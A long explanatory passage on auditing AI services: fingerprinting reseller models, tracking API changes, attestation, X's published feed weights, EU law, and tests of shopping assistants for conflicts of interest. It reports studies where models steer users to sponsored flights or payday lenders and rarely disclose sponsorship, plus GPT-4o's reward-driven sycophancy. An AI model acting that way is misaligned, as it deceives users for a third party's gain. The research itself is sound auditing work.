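Outsiders don't have the weights of models such as GPT-5 or Gemini, but they can compare a reseller's responses with those from the developer's own API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for unofficial resellers, which sell access to such models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which sends specially written prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution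 that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but not proof, and that it applies only to the period of the test.

### Watching for later changes

A test that costs a dollar becomes expensive when run every hour on hundreds of services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make hourly checks affordable by using probabilities instead of text. Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded these logarithms. The values vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers averaged several readings and used the same kind of shuffling test as before.

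They compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. The detection score below is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 algebra questions from an exam benchmark | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
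| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is very large. The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They had asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

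Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it can miss changes made with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute and alters a model only slightly. It detects only changes made after monitoring starts, so it would miss a model that the host had substituted from the beginning. It also requires some cooperation from the host. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there.

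*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need log probabilities. The test looks for prompts at which two tokens are tied for most likely, because a small change in the model can then alter which one comes out. A tester can see this from the text alone. The paper reports costs 30 times lower than those of existing methods, and performance similar to the best tests that use log probabilities.

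### Faults and rerouting at the large providers

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating in late August. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults. The first was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make a model overlook the most likely next token.

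Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outsider would also have struggled to detect it. With 0.8% of requests affected, someone who sent 200 independent requests would have had about a 20% chance of hitting no misrouted ones, and otherwise would probably have hit only one or two. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account of its mistakes makes this claim more believable, but users can't check it without the company's server records.

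Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another decline, in March and April 2026, to three changes in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and two related products. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning and announced this inside the product. A bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. A new hidden instruction to keep answers short also reduced the quality of its code, by 3% on one later test. The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested the model through it would not have detected the decline.

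Stella Laurenzo got better evidence from saved records. According to InfoQ (2026), she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm all her claims, but it closely fits the symptoms she described. The bookkeeper could look for a similar shift in her assistant's purchases if she had kept its activity logs from before the change.

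A provider may also switch models on purpose. In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users complained that the service was overriding their choice of model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a system that could move individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the routing off and often couldn't tell when it happened. Switching someone in distress to a more careful model may serve their interests even though it overrides their preference, but they would need to know about the switch to judge that for themselves.

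Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But Cai and colleagues easily changed a model's answer to that question with a hidden instruction, so the reply is best treated as a statement by the provider. OpenAI later also used rerouting in Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that requests resembling cyberattacks may go to GPT-5.2 instead of the newer model. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* shows that OpenAI planned to notify users of this but had not yet started. The same thread describes a clearer arrangement for API customers, who would get an error message if OpenAI suspended their access to the newer model.

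### How attestation works

All these tests infer the program from its behaviour. Attestation provides more direct evidence, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it has loaded. Apple built Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* around this idea. The service runs AI requests that need larger models than an iPhone or Mac can handle. As Apple described the design in 2024, it works roughly like this:

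1. **Publication.** Apple publishes the software for every production version and records it in an append-only log, to which it can add entries but from which it can't secretly remove any.
2. **Measurement.** When a server starts, a dedicated security processor called the Secure Enclave checks the software. The measurement is a hash, a short string calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters even one character of it.
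3. **Signature.** The Secure Enclave signs a statement of the measurement with a key that it generates and protects.
4. **Check by the device.** The user's phone or computer verifies the signature and looks for the measurement in the public log. It sends the request only if both checks succeed.

Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promises about the log and the device's check. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, has excerpted Apple's security guide, which describes the Secure Enclave's role.

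Suppose the log lists version 12 with the measurement 7f3a, and someone at Apple alters a server's software so that it copies users' requests to an advertiser. The measurement becomes c91e, and the user's phone won't send anything to the server because c91e isn't in the log. Apple could add c91e to the log so that the phone would accept the server, but the altered software would then be public and a researcher could find the copying. The log makes it hard for a company to run bad software in secret, though it can't stop the company from running it. This protection depends on people reading what Apple publishes. ConductAtlas' *Verifiable Transparency and Public Software Inspection* notes that the publication includes a signed inventory of components, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools and documentation to outside researchers.

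Cai and colleagues point out that attestation moves the user's trust from the host to the hardware maker. This helps when the two are different companies, for instance when a small host uses Nvidia's processors, but it helps less with Apple, which designs the Secure Enclave and also runs the service.

This kind of protection adds little computing overhead. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia processor with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection slowed text generation by less than 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%. With a single request, it slowed output by about 15%. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, since hosts have to offer attestation and somebody has to publish trustworthy measurements to check it against. The measurement also has to cover the model's weights, not just the code that loads them, or the host could attest to the right code and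 still load the wrong model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The host publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then sends a proof with each answer, showing that the committed weights produced that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, so a company could use this method and still keep its model secret. The customer still needs a trusted source to confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

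Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues cited zkLLM, a 2024 system that took several minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion weights, and said this took too much computing for busy servers. If a proof took five minutes and the bookkeeper's assistant called its model 200 times a day, one day's proofs would take nearly 17 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but attestation added only a few per cent overhead on a busy server. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, needs considerably less computing because it uses a special kind of hash instead of a proof, but it too needs the host's cooperation.

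### A verified program can still serve someone else

If the bookkeeper's provider adopted attestation in full, including for the weights, she could be confident that her assistant runs version 12, but version 12 might still favour shops that pay the provider. A researcher could find this preference by reading the published software if it came from an instruction there. But if it came from training on completed purchases, it would be in the weights, and finding it would take a different kind of audit that examines how the model tends to behave. The measurement would match in either case.

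Apple's servers check their software when they start, but a startup check also misses changes a system makes to itself later. The bookkeeper's assistant, for example, keeps writing notes and rules, and its rule about which shops to try first is a line of text in a memory file. Two copies of the assistant could have identical measurements, load different memory files and buy toner from different shops.

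The provider could measure the memory file after every change, but it couldn't publish the user's private notes for researchers to inspect. It could give her a hash of each version, which would prove that the file had changed without showing whether the change was good for her. She would need a readable log of the assistant's own edits to judge that.

Attestation also has to cover the updater, the part of the system that decides which changes take effect. If the updater installs anything the provider has signed, the provider can still replace the whole assistant at any time. Restricting the updater to versions from a public log at least gives researchers a chance to examine them. For changes the assistant makes itself, attestation could establish the starting system and the update rule. An auditor would also need records of the assistant's actions and the feedback it received to replay the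 update and confirm that it produces the system now running.

A memory that changes also complicates the statistical tests. A trusted copy without the bookkeeper's notes would answer differently from her assistant even if both used the same model, and hourly monitoring could raise an alarm every time the assistant wrote something down. A tester could avoid this by clearing the memory first, but would then be testing an assistant that the bookkeeper doesn't use.

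## Publishing what X's recommendation feed optimises

With attestation, the bookkeeper could verify which program is running, but not what its makers trained or tuned it to increase. Companies seldom publish that in a form anyone can use for calculations. The social network X, known as Twitter until July 2023, is a partial exception. It has released code for its "For You" feed several times since March 2023, and has sometimes included the numbers that determine how much a like or a reply counts.

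The feed is a simpler case than the bookkeeper's assistant because it only chooses which posts she sees. But it chooses on her behalf, the company that runs it has its own interests, and it keeps learning from what she does.

### How the feed scores a post

When someone opens the feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. There were about 1,700 in the 2025 version, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Some come from accounts the reader follows and others from strangers. A model then predicts how likely this reader is to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

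score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top, subject to filters and later adjustments. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the ten weights that Twitter put in its public repository in 2023:

| Predicted action | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet (now called a repost) | 1.0 |
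| Click on the post that counts as "good" (two versions) | 11.0 and 10.0 |
| "Good" click on a profile | 12.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75.0 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74.0 |
| Report | −369.0 |

Other accounts of the repository match the table. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which simulates the feed, takes the same values for likes, retweets and replies from the published weights. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analyst who found the same ratios in the repository's documentation: the weight for a reply was 27 times the weight for a like, or 150 times if the author then engaged with the reply.

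Suppose the bookkeeper's feed has two candidates. One is a stranger's provocative claim about tax rules, which the model gives a 4% chance of a like from her and a 5% chance of a reply. The other is a friend's holiday photo, with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Leaving out all other actions and adjustments, the scores are

claim: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.695

photo: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.285

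The feed ranks the claim above the photo, even though she is more than seven times as likely to like the photo. The formula gives her reply the same weight whether it is friendly or a furious correction. The negative weights can reverse the order. If the model also predicted a 1% chance that she would mark the claim "not interested", the claim's score would fall by 0.74, to below zero.

These weights apply to the chance that a particular reader will like or report a post, not to counts of likes or reports. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to affect the score. People often misread the weights as exchange rates between actions that have already happened. For example, the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a website built on the 2023 code, concludes that a post needs 738 likes to make up for one report.

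According to Twitter's documentation, quoted on the same website, the company originally set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score, and had since "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics". The passage doesn't name those metrics, so a reader who knows all ten weights still doesn't know what the company ultimately tunes them to increase.

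### What the code left out

The formula was not in the code that Twitter released in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that companies store such weights separately because they adjust them often. Twitter had to publish the weights in a separate file, which it had already changed once by the time he wrote. According to Landian News, the company said that the earlier weights dated from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive.

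Narayanan still considered the formula the most important part of the release, and the first of its kind from a major platform. He welcomed the large penalty for negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. But Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them, which he said it couldn't release without violating users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside the company could work out why a particular post reached a particular person.

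Bekavac and Mayer examined a later release, from September 2025, with roughly 615,000 lines of code. They started from the code that assembles the finished timeline and traced each decision back to its source. At 13 places, the source was outside the release. The models that score posts were missing, as were the instructions and definitions behind the labels that Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, attaches to posts. All 30 ranking weights were set to 0.0, so the published formula would give every post a score of zero. X sets the real values while the system is running and can use different values for different groups of users.

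The release also included code that the feed no longer used. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings in it that the 2025 release didn't define, including one that helped verified authors reach people who didn't follow them. An auditor who didn't check whether the live feed could run this code might have reported an advantage that no longer existed.

If an author had a paid blue checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan warned that this didn't mean two or four times the reach, which only Twitter could measure. In the 2025 code, these multipliers were gone or inactive, but the author's checkmark had become an input to the ranking model. It may now raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect. The code alone doesn't show which, so outsiders would need the trained model, or at least permission to score the same post with and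 without the checkmark.

Grok can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral, but the released code doesn't fully show how X uses the label. According to a comment in the code, it is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can also record how many posts of each kind it showed to each user, if X turns the recording on. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell whether it is on, or whether the counts feed into advertising or other models.

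### The 2026 releases

In January 2026 X published a new repository for a rewritten feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reproduces Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The documentation in xAI's *x-algorithm* describes a Grok-based ranking model called Phoenix and a final score that is still a weighted combination of predicted actions. According to a passage quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the rewrite removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules. The code is therefore easier to read but reveals less about the feed, since more of the system's behaviour is in the trained model. Researchers told Engadget, in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the January release lacked the kind of openness that would help anyone understand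 how X works.

X published much more on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news story *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the company added the working weights and the code that filters posts. The technology site TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, put the codebase at 10 to 15 times its previous size. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people outside the company could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker.

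The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* goes through the new code in detail. Its author used AI to trace the repository, so the details deserve some caution, though Antipov gives the same 40-to-1 ratio between copying a post's link and liking it. The model now makes about sixty predictions per post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5. The weight for a report is −234. Several adjustments follow the sum:

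- Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the reader follows.
- Each further post by the same author keeps less of its score, down to a minimum of 25%.
- The system can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th place.
- If two people follow each other, an original post by one of them can get a weight of 20 for the other's predicted reply, instead of 5.

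With the same probabilities as before, the claim about tax rules now scores (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5) × 0.75, or about 0.20. The photo scores 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.35 if it qualifies for the friends' bonus, so the order reverses. The new model might predict different probabilities, but the example shows a change in what X chose to favour, which outsiders couldn't have seen in the 2025 code with its zeros.

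The code also shows that the system can reorder posts after ranking them, partly for advertisers' benefit. It separates posts that are safe to show next to advertisements from those that are not, so that advertisements appear only beside the safe ones. A reader could not tell from the feed that a post had moved for this reason.

Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the grounds that spammers could use them to avoid detection. To reproduce the bookkeeper's feed, an outsider would also need her history on X and what the live model has learned about her, and neither can sensibly go into a public repository. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, experts from the German media research institute thought that publishing the code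 revealed little, partly because it was unclear what data the AI behind the feed relied on.

Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code and weights it published. X let researchers who specialise in recommendation systems read the August code before its release, but reading code doesn't show what runs on the company's servers. Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check that the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). There is no public sign yet that such a check has taken place. Attestation could provide one. For now, the published weights are X's own statement about its system, although a far more precise one than most companies make.

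X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where users can download the labels that may limit the visibility of their account or posts. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said it wants people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". The page is more useful to people who write posts than to people who read them. It doesn't explain why other people's posts appeared in a user's feed, and it is open only to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month.

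### What users said they wanted

Researchers can study the feed's effects without seeing its code. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked with those that a chronological feed would have shown. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from their ranked feed and hid them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

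The posts the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious, whereas the researchers had expected the ranked feed to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions.

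Participants did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. Yet earlier randomised experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The feed would therefore look like a success if X judged it by time spent, but not if X asked people about the political posts. Engagement has the same weakness here as the thumbs-up ratings used to train GPT-4o.

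Asking users what they want has drawbacks too. The researchers also built each person a feed from the collected posts that person had valued most. These feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The bookkeeper might sincerely prefer such a feed, but it might not be in her interests.

These results are limited evidence about the formula. The chronological feed contained only accounts the person followed, while the ranked feed could include strangers, so some of the difference may come from which accounts' posts were included rather than how the algorithm ordered them. The participants were paid online workers who answered questions about a few posts. The study ended a month before Twitter published any weights, so nobody can say which values produced those feeds.

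In a newer and longer experiment, researchers randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Nature Asia summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. People assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more with X, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm showed them more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or whom they followed.

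Because of this asymmetry, turning the algorithmic feed off may not undo its influence. A likely reason is that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, and those accounts then fill the chronological feed. The bookkeeper's chronological feed therefore does not show what she would have chosen without the algorithm. The results also appeared two and a half years after the experiment, and a month after X had published a rewritten system. They are good evidence about the feed of 2023, but applying them to today's feed means assuming that the two behave alike.

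### Why fixed weights do not fix the feed

The feed could change a great deal even if X never changed the weights again, because the formula also depends on the predicted probabilities. Hootsuite's *Twitter reveals how its recommendation algorithm works* quotes Twitter's 2023 statement that its ranking model was "continuously trained on Tweet interactions". A system that keeps training on users' reactions is modifying itself, even when the published formula stays the same.

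Suppose the bookkeeper rarely argues online. The model estimates a 2% chance that she will like an angry post about tax and a 1% chance that she will reply, which gives the post a score of 0.145 under the 2023 weights. A useful post from one of her suppliers has a 20% chance of a like and the same 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.235 and ranks higher. Then, during a bad week, she replies to several angry posts. If the model raises its estimate of the chance that she will reply to the next one from 1% to 4%, the angry post's score rises to 0.55 and it overtakes the supplier's. Seeing more angry posts gives her more chances to reply, and each reply gives the model more evidence that she will reply to others like it.

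In the 2026 system this can happen even without retraining. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the model combines what it has learned about each user over time with a record of their recent actions, so new actions can change its predictions immediately. Users who know that replies count for more than likes also have a reason to write posts that provoke replies, and those posts then become training data. Narayanan calls this feedback loop between users and the algorithm one of the three things that matter most for understanding a feed's effects, along with the feed's settings and its trained models. He also argues that data matters much more than code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than the same algorithm trained on different data.

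With the published weights, outsiders can still rule out some explanations and calculate what a change in settings would do if the predictions stayed the same. To learn how the feed behaves, an auditor would also need dated copies of the model, or repeated measurements like those of Milli and colleagues. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that X publish each version as it goes live. When the code first came out in March 2023, Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received substantive updates in July 2023 and September 2025. Even at one change every 48 hours, the live system would have changed about 400 times between those dates.

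### What European law requires

X published its code voluntarily, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society, and give approved researchers access to the non-public data needed to study those risks. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommendation system works.

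A platform could meet its duty to explain by telling users that replies count for more than likes, without saying whether they count twice or 27 times as much. That might satisfy an ordinary reader but not an auditor, though researchers' right of access may help. The law doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. They present their 13 gaps as a list of things to ask for, such as the live weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and the model's sensitivity to a paid checkmark.

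The European Commission has fined X under this law, but not over how it ranks posts. In July 2024 it reached the preliminary view that the blue checkmark was deceptive, because it looked like verification but required only a paid subscription. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches concerning the checkmark's design, its public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The data-access breach matters most to auditors, who can't compare a published formula with the feed's behaviour without that data. The Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's use in the EU.

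### Published targets for language models

Companies that make language models also publish targets, but in words. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a software developer and a user give conflicting ones. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values and priorities the company wants the model to have, and Anthropic says it uses the document in training. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which are instructions that users don't see in the chat. It began in May 2025, after a change to the prompt, which it called unauthorised, made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

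The system prompt is a working part of the product, like X's ranking weights. Anyone who can send the model their own instructions can try the published prompt, or delete a sentence from it and compare the answers. The other two documents state what the company intends. They affect a model only as far as its training examples and rewards reflect them, and none of the three companies publishes its full set of rewards. X, by contrast, has published its weights but not the metrics it tunes them to improve.

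A company's training can reward behaviour that the company doesn't intend. When OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, its Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the thumbs-up signal added to the training appears to have rewarded it. Someone who had read only the specification would have predicted the wrong behaviour, and having the rule did not prevent the release.

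A written target gives outsiders something definite to test. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues took more than 100 statements from developers' published specifications, generated prompts to test each one, and used language models to judge whether the answers complied. They covered 16 models from six developers and found shortfalls of up to 20%, even when a developer's own model was the judge. Automated judges wrongly pass some answers and wrongly fail others, so the exact figure matters less than the finding that models often failed by their own developers' standards. Testers can repeat the exercise after every update without the provider's help, though the results apply only to the model, not to an assistant built on it.

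## Testing a shopping assistant for conflicts of interest

A company can publish a rule that its shopping assistant should put the user first and still earn more from some purchases than from others. A bookkeeper who uses the assistant to buy toner therefore has good reason to ask whether money influenced its choice. Researchers can test for this without seeing the code or the weights by making the same request with and without a commercial tie, such as a commission, and comparing what the assistant picks.

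### Amazon's shopping agents

Amazon introduced an agent called "Buy for Me" in April 2025. When Amazon doesn't sell a product, the agent can buy it from another company's website while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon merged the agent into Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes both services.

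Amazon earns its usual margin when the shopper buys on Amazon, and learns what she bought from a competitor when she buys elsewhere through the app. It also sells advertising, which gives it a reason to have the agent favour the brands that pay. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether the user's interests come before Amazon's margins and advertising relationships.

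This is evidence that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers, not that it does so. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon could "potentially steer" recommendations towards its advertisers, but they report no purchase in which it did. Amazon also has a reason to hold back, since shoppers who discover that the assistant overcharges them may stop using it, but this reason is weakest when shoppers can't detect the overcharging.

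### Advertising in chatbots

General chatbots now have a similar conflict. Google extended advertising to the AI Overviews in its desktop search results in May 2025, and to eleven more countries by December. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning about $100 million a year from them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the advertisements to 31 European markets in August, and that they are most likely to appear when people ask what to buy, in 10–14% of sessions.

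An advertisement beside an answer doesn't show that anyone paid for the answer itself. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Yet the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. The audit didn't measure the influence of advertisers, so it can't show whether they steered the recommendations.

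On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The designation brings independent audits and access to data for researchers, which may produce better evidence about ChatGPT.

### What happens when a company asks for sponsored sales

The clearest evidence that language models will favour a sponsor comes from simulations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. Each model chose between a cheap flight and one that cost almost twice as much, from an airline that had a deal with the assistant's owner. The hidden instructions suggested giving sponsors priority but didn't require it. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended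 the sponsored flight more than half the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models whose developers publish the weights and two older OpenAI models, using 100 trials for each. The rates varied widely in both studies:

| Model | Study | Recommended the sponsored flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Wu and colleagues | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Maier and colleagues | 81% |
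| Qwen 3 Next | Wu and colleagues | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | Wu and colleagues | 50% |
| GPT-4o | Maier and colleagues | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Wu and colleagues | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Wu and colleagues | 28% |
| Phi-4-mini | Maier and colleagues | 17% |

Wu and colleagues found that a low rate didn't guarantee disclosure: 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight in 64% of trials when the customer seemed well off and in 49% when the customer seemed poor. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. A test with an invented customer may therefore poorly predict how an assistant treats the bookkeeper.

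Sponsorship could cause worse harm than higher prices. When the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial distress, the two OpenAI models that Maier and colleagues tested promoted a lender in all 200 trials. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, which would also have counted replies that warned against the lenders. They read 30 replies and put the resulting error below 2%, but finding no errors in 30 replies would only support a limit of about 10%.

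These experiments show how models respond when a company asks them to favour its sponsors, but they aren't evidence that any company has done so in a real product.

When users in the flight experiment first asked for a neutral comparison table, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten models with published weights, and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The bookkeeper could easily add this request to her instructions. It would help less if her provider had already removed the cheaper shops from the list given to the model.

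A shopper can't rely on the assistant's tone to reveal that a product is sponsored. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 experiment with book recommendations, models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. When sponsored books were placed in the conversation but the models weren't told to persuade, they described those books the same way as the others.

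### Preferences that nobody paid for

A model can also favour a product for reasons unrelated to payment. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models almost always picked familiar brands when the products were otherwise identical, but that this preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents choosing between equivalent tools favoured certain providers and certain positions in the list.

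Sellers can influence an agent without making a deal with its provider. Stöckl and Nitu (2025) tested travel-booking agents in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* and found that the agents neither ignored advertisements nor systematically avoided them. The agents responded most to keywords and structured data such as prices, so a hotel might win bookings just by rewriting its advertisement.

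There is less evidence on whether assistants favour their own company's products. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured whatever identity researchers assigned them, even if it was false. An assistant whose instructions identify it as Amazon's might favour Amazon's products for the same reason. That is a guess, but a tester could check it by changing only the company name in the instructions.

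### How a paired test works

A paired test separates the effect of a commercial tie from all these other preferences. The tester gives one request, such as "reorder black toner for this printer", to two copies of the assistant. Both copies have the same memory and see the same products and prices in the same order, but only one copy's instructions mention a commission. An assistant that picks a brand because it is famous will tend to pick it both times.

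Here is an invented result for 20 such pairs:

| | Sponsored item without the tie | Another item without the tie | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sponsored item with the tie** | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| **Another item with the tie** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The assistant chose the sponsored item 15 times with the tie and 9 times without it. In 12 pairs, it made the same choice both times. In the other 8, it chose the sponsored item only with the tie 7 times and only without the tie once.

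Some choices would change by chance even if the tie had no effect. But those changes should then go in each direction equally often, like heads and tails. Of the 2⁸ = 256 ways that eight coins can land, eight have exactly one tail and one has none. Doubling the total, because a split of 1 to 7 would have been just as uneven, gives the exact two-sided p-value:

p = 2 × (8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 0.07

By the usual threshold of 0.05, the tester can't rule out chance. But that doesn't show the assistant is unbiased. The best estimate is still that the tie raised the sponsored share by 30 percentage points, from 45% to 75%. With 40 pairs and the same proportions (14 changes towards the sponsored item and 2 away), the p-value would be about 0.004.

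The tester also needs to know how much the changes cost. If the sponsored toner costs $6 more, the six extra sponsored orders (seven gained, one lost) add $36 to the total, an average of $1.80 over the 20 orders. If it costs the same and prints just as well, the bookkeeper loses little, but the provider still profits from a choice it influenced.

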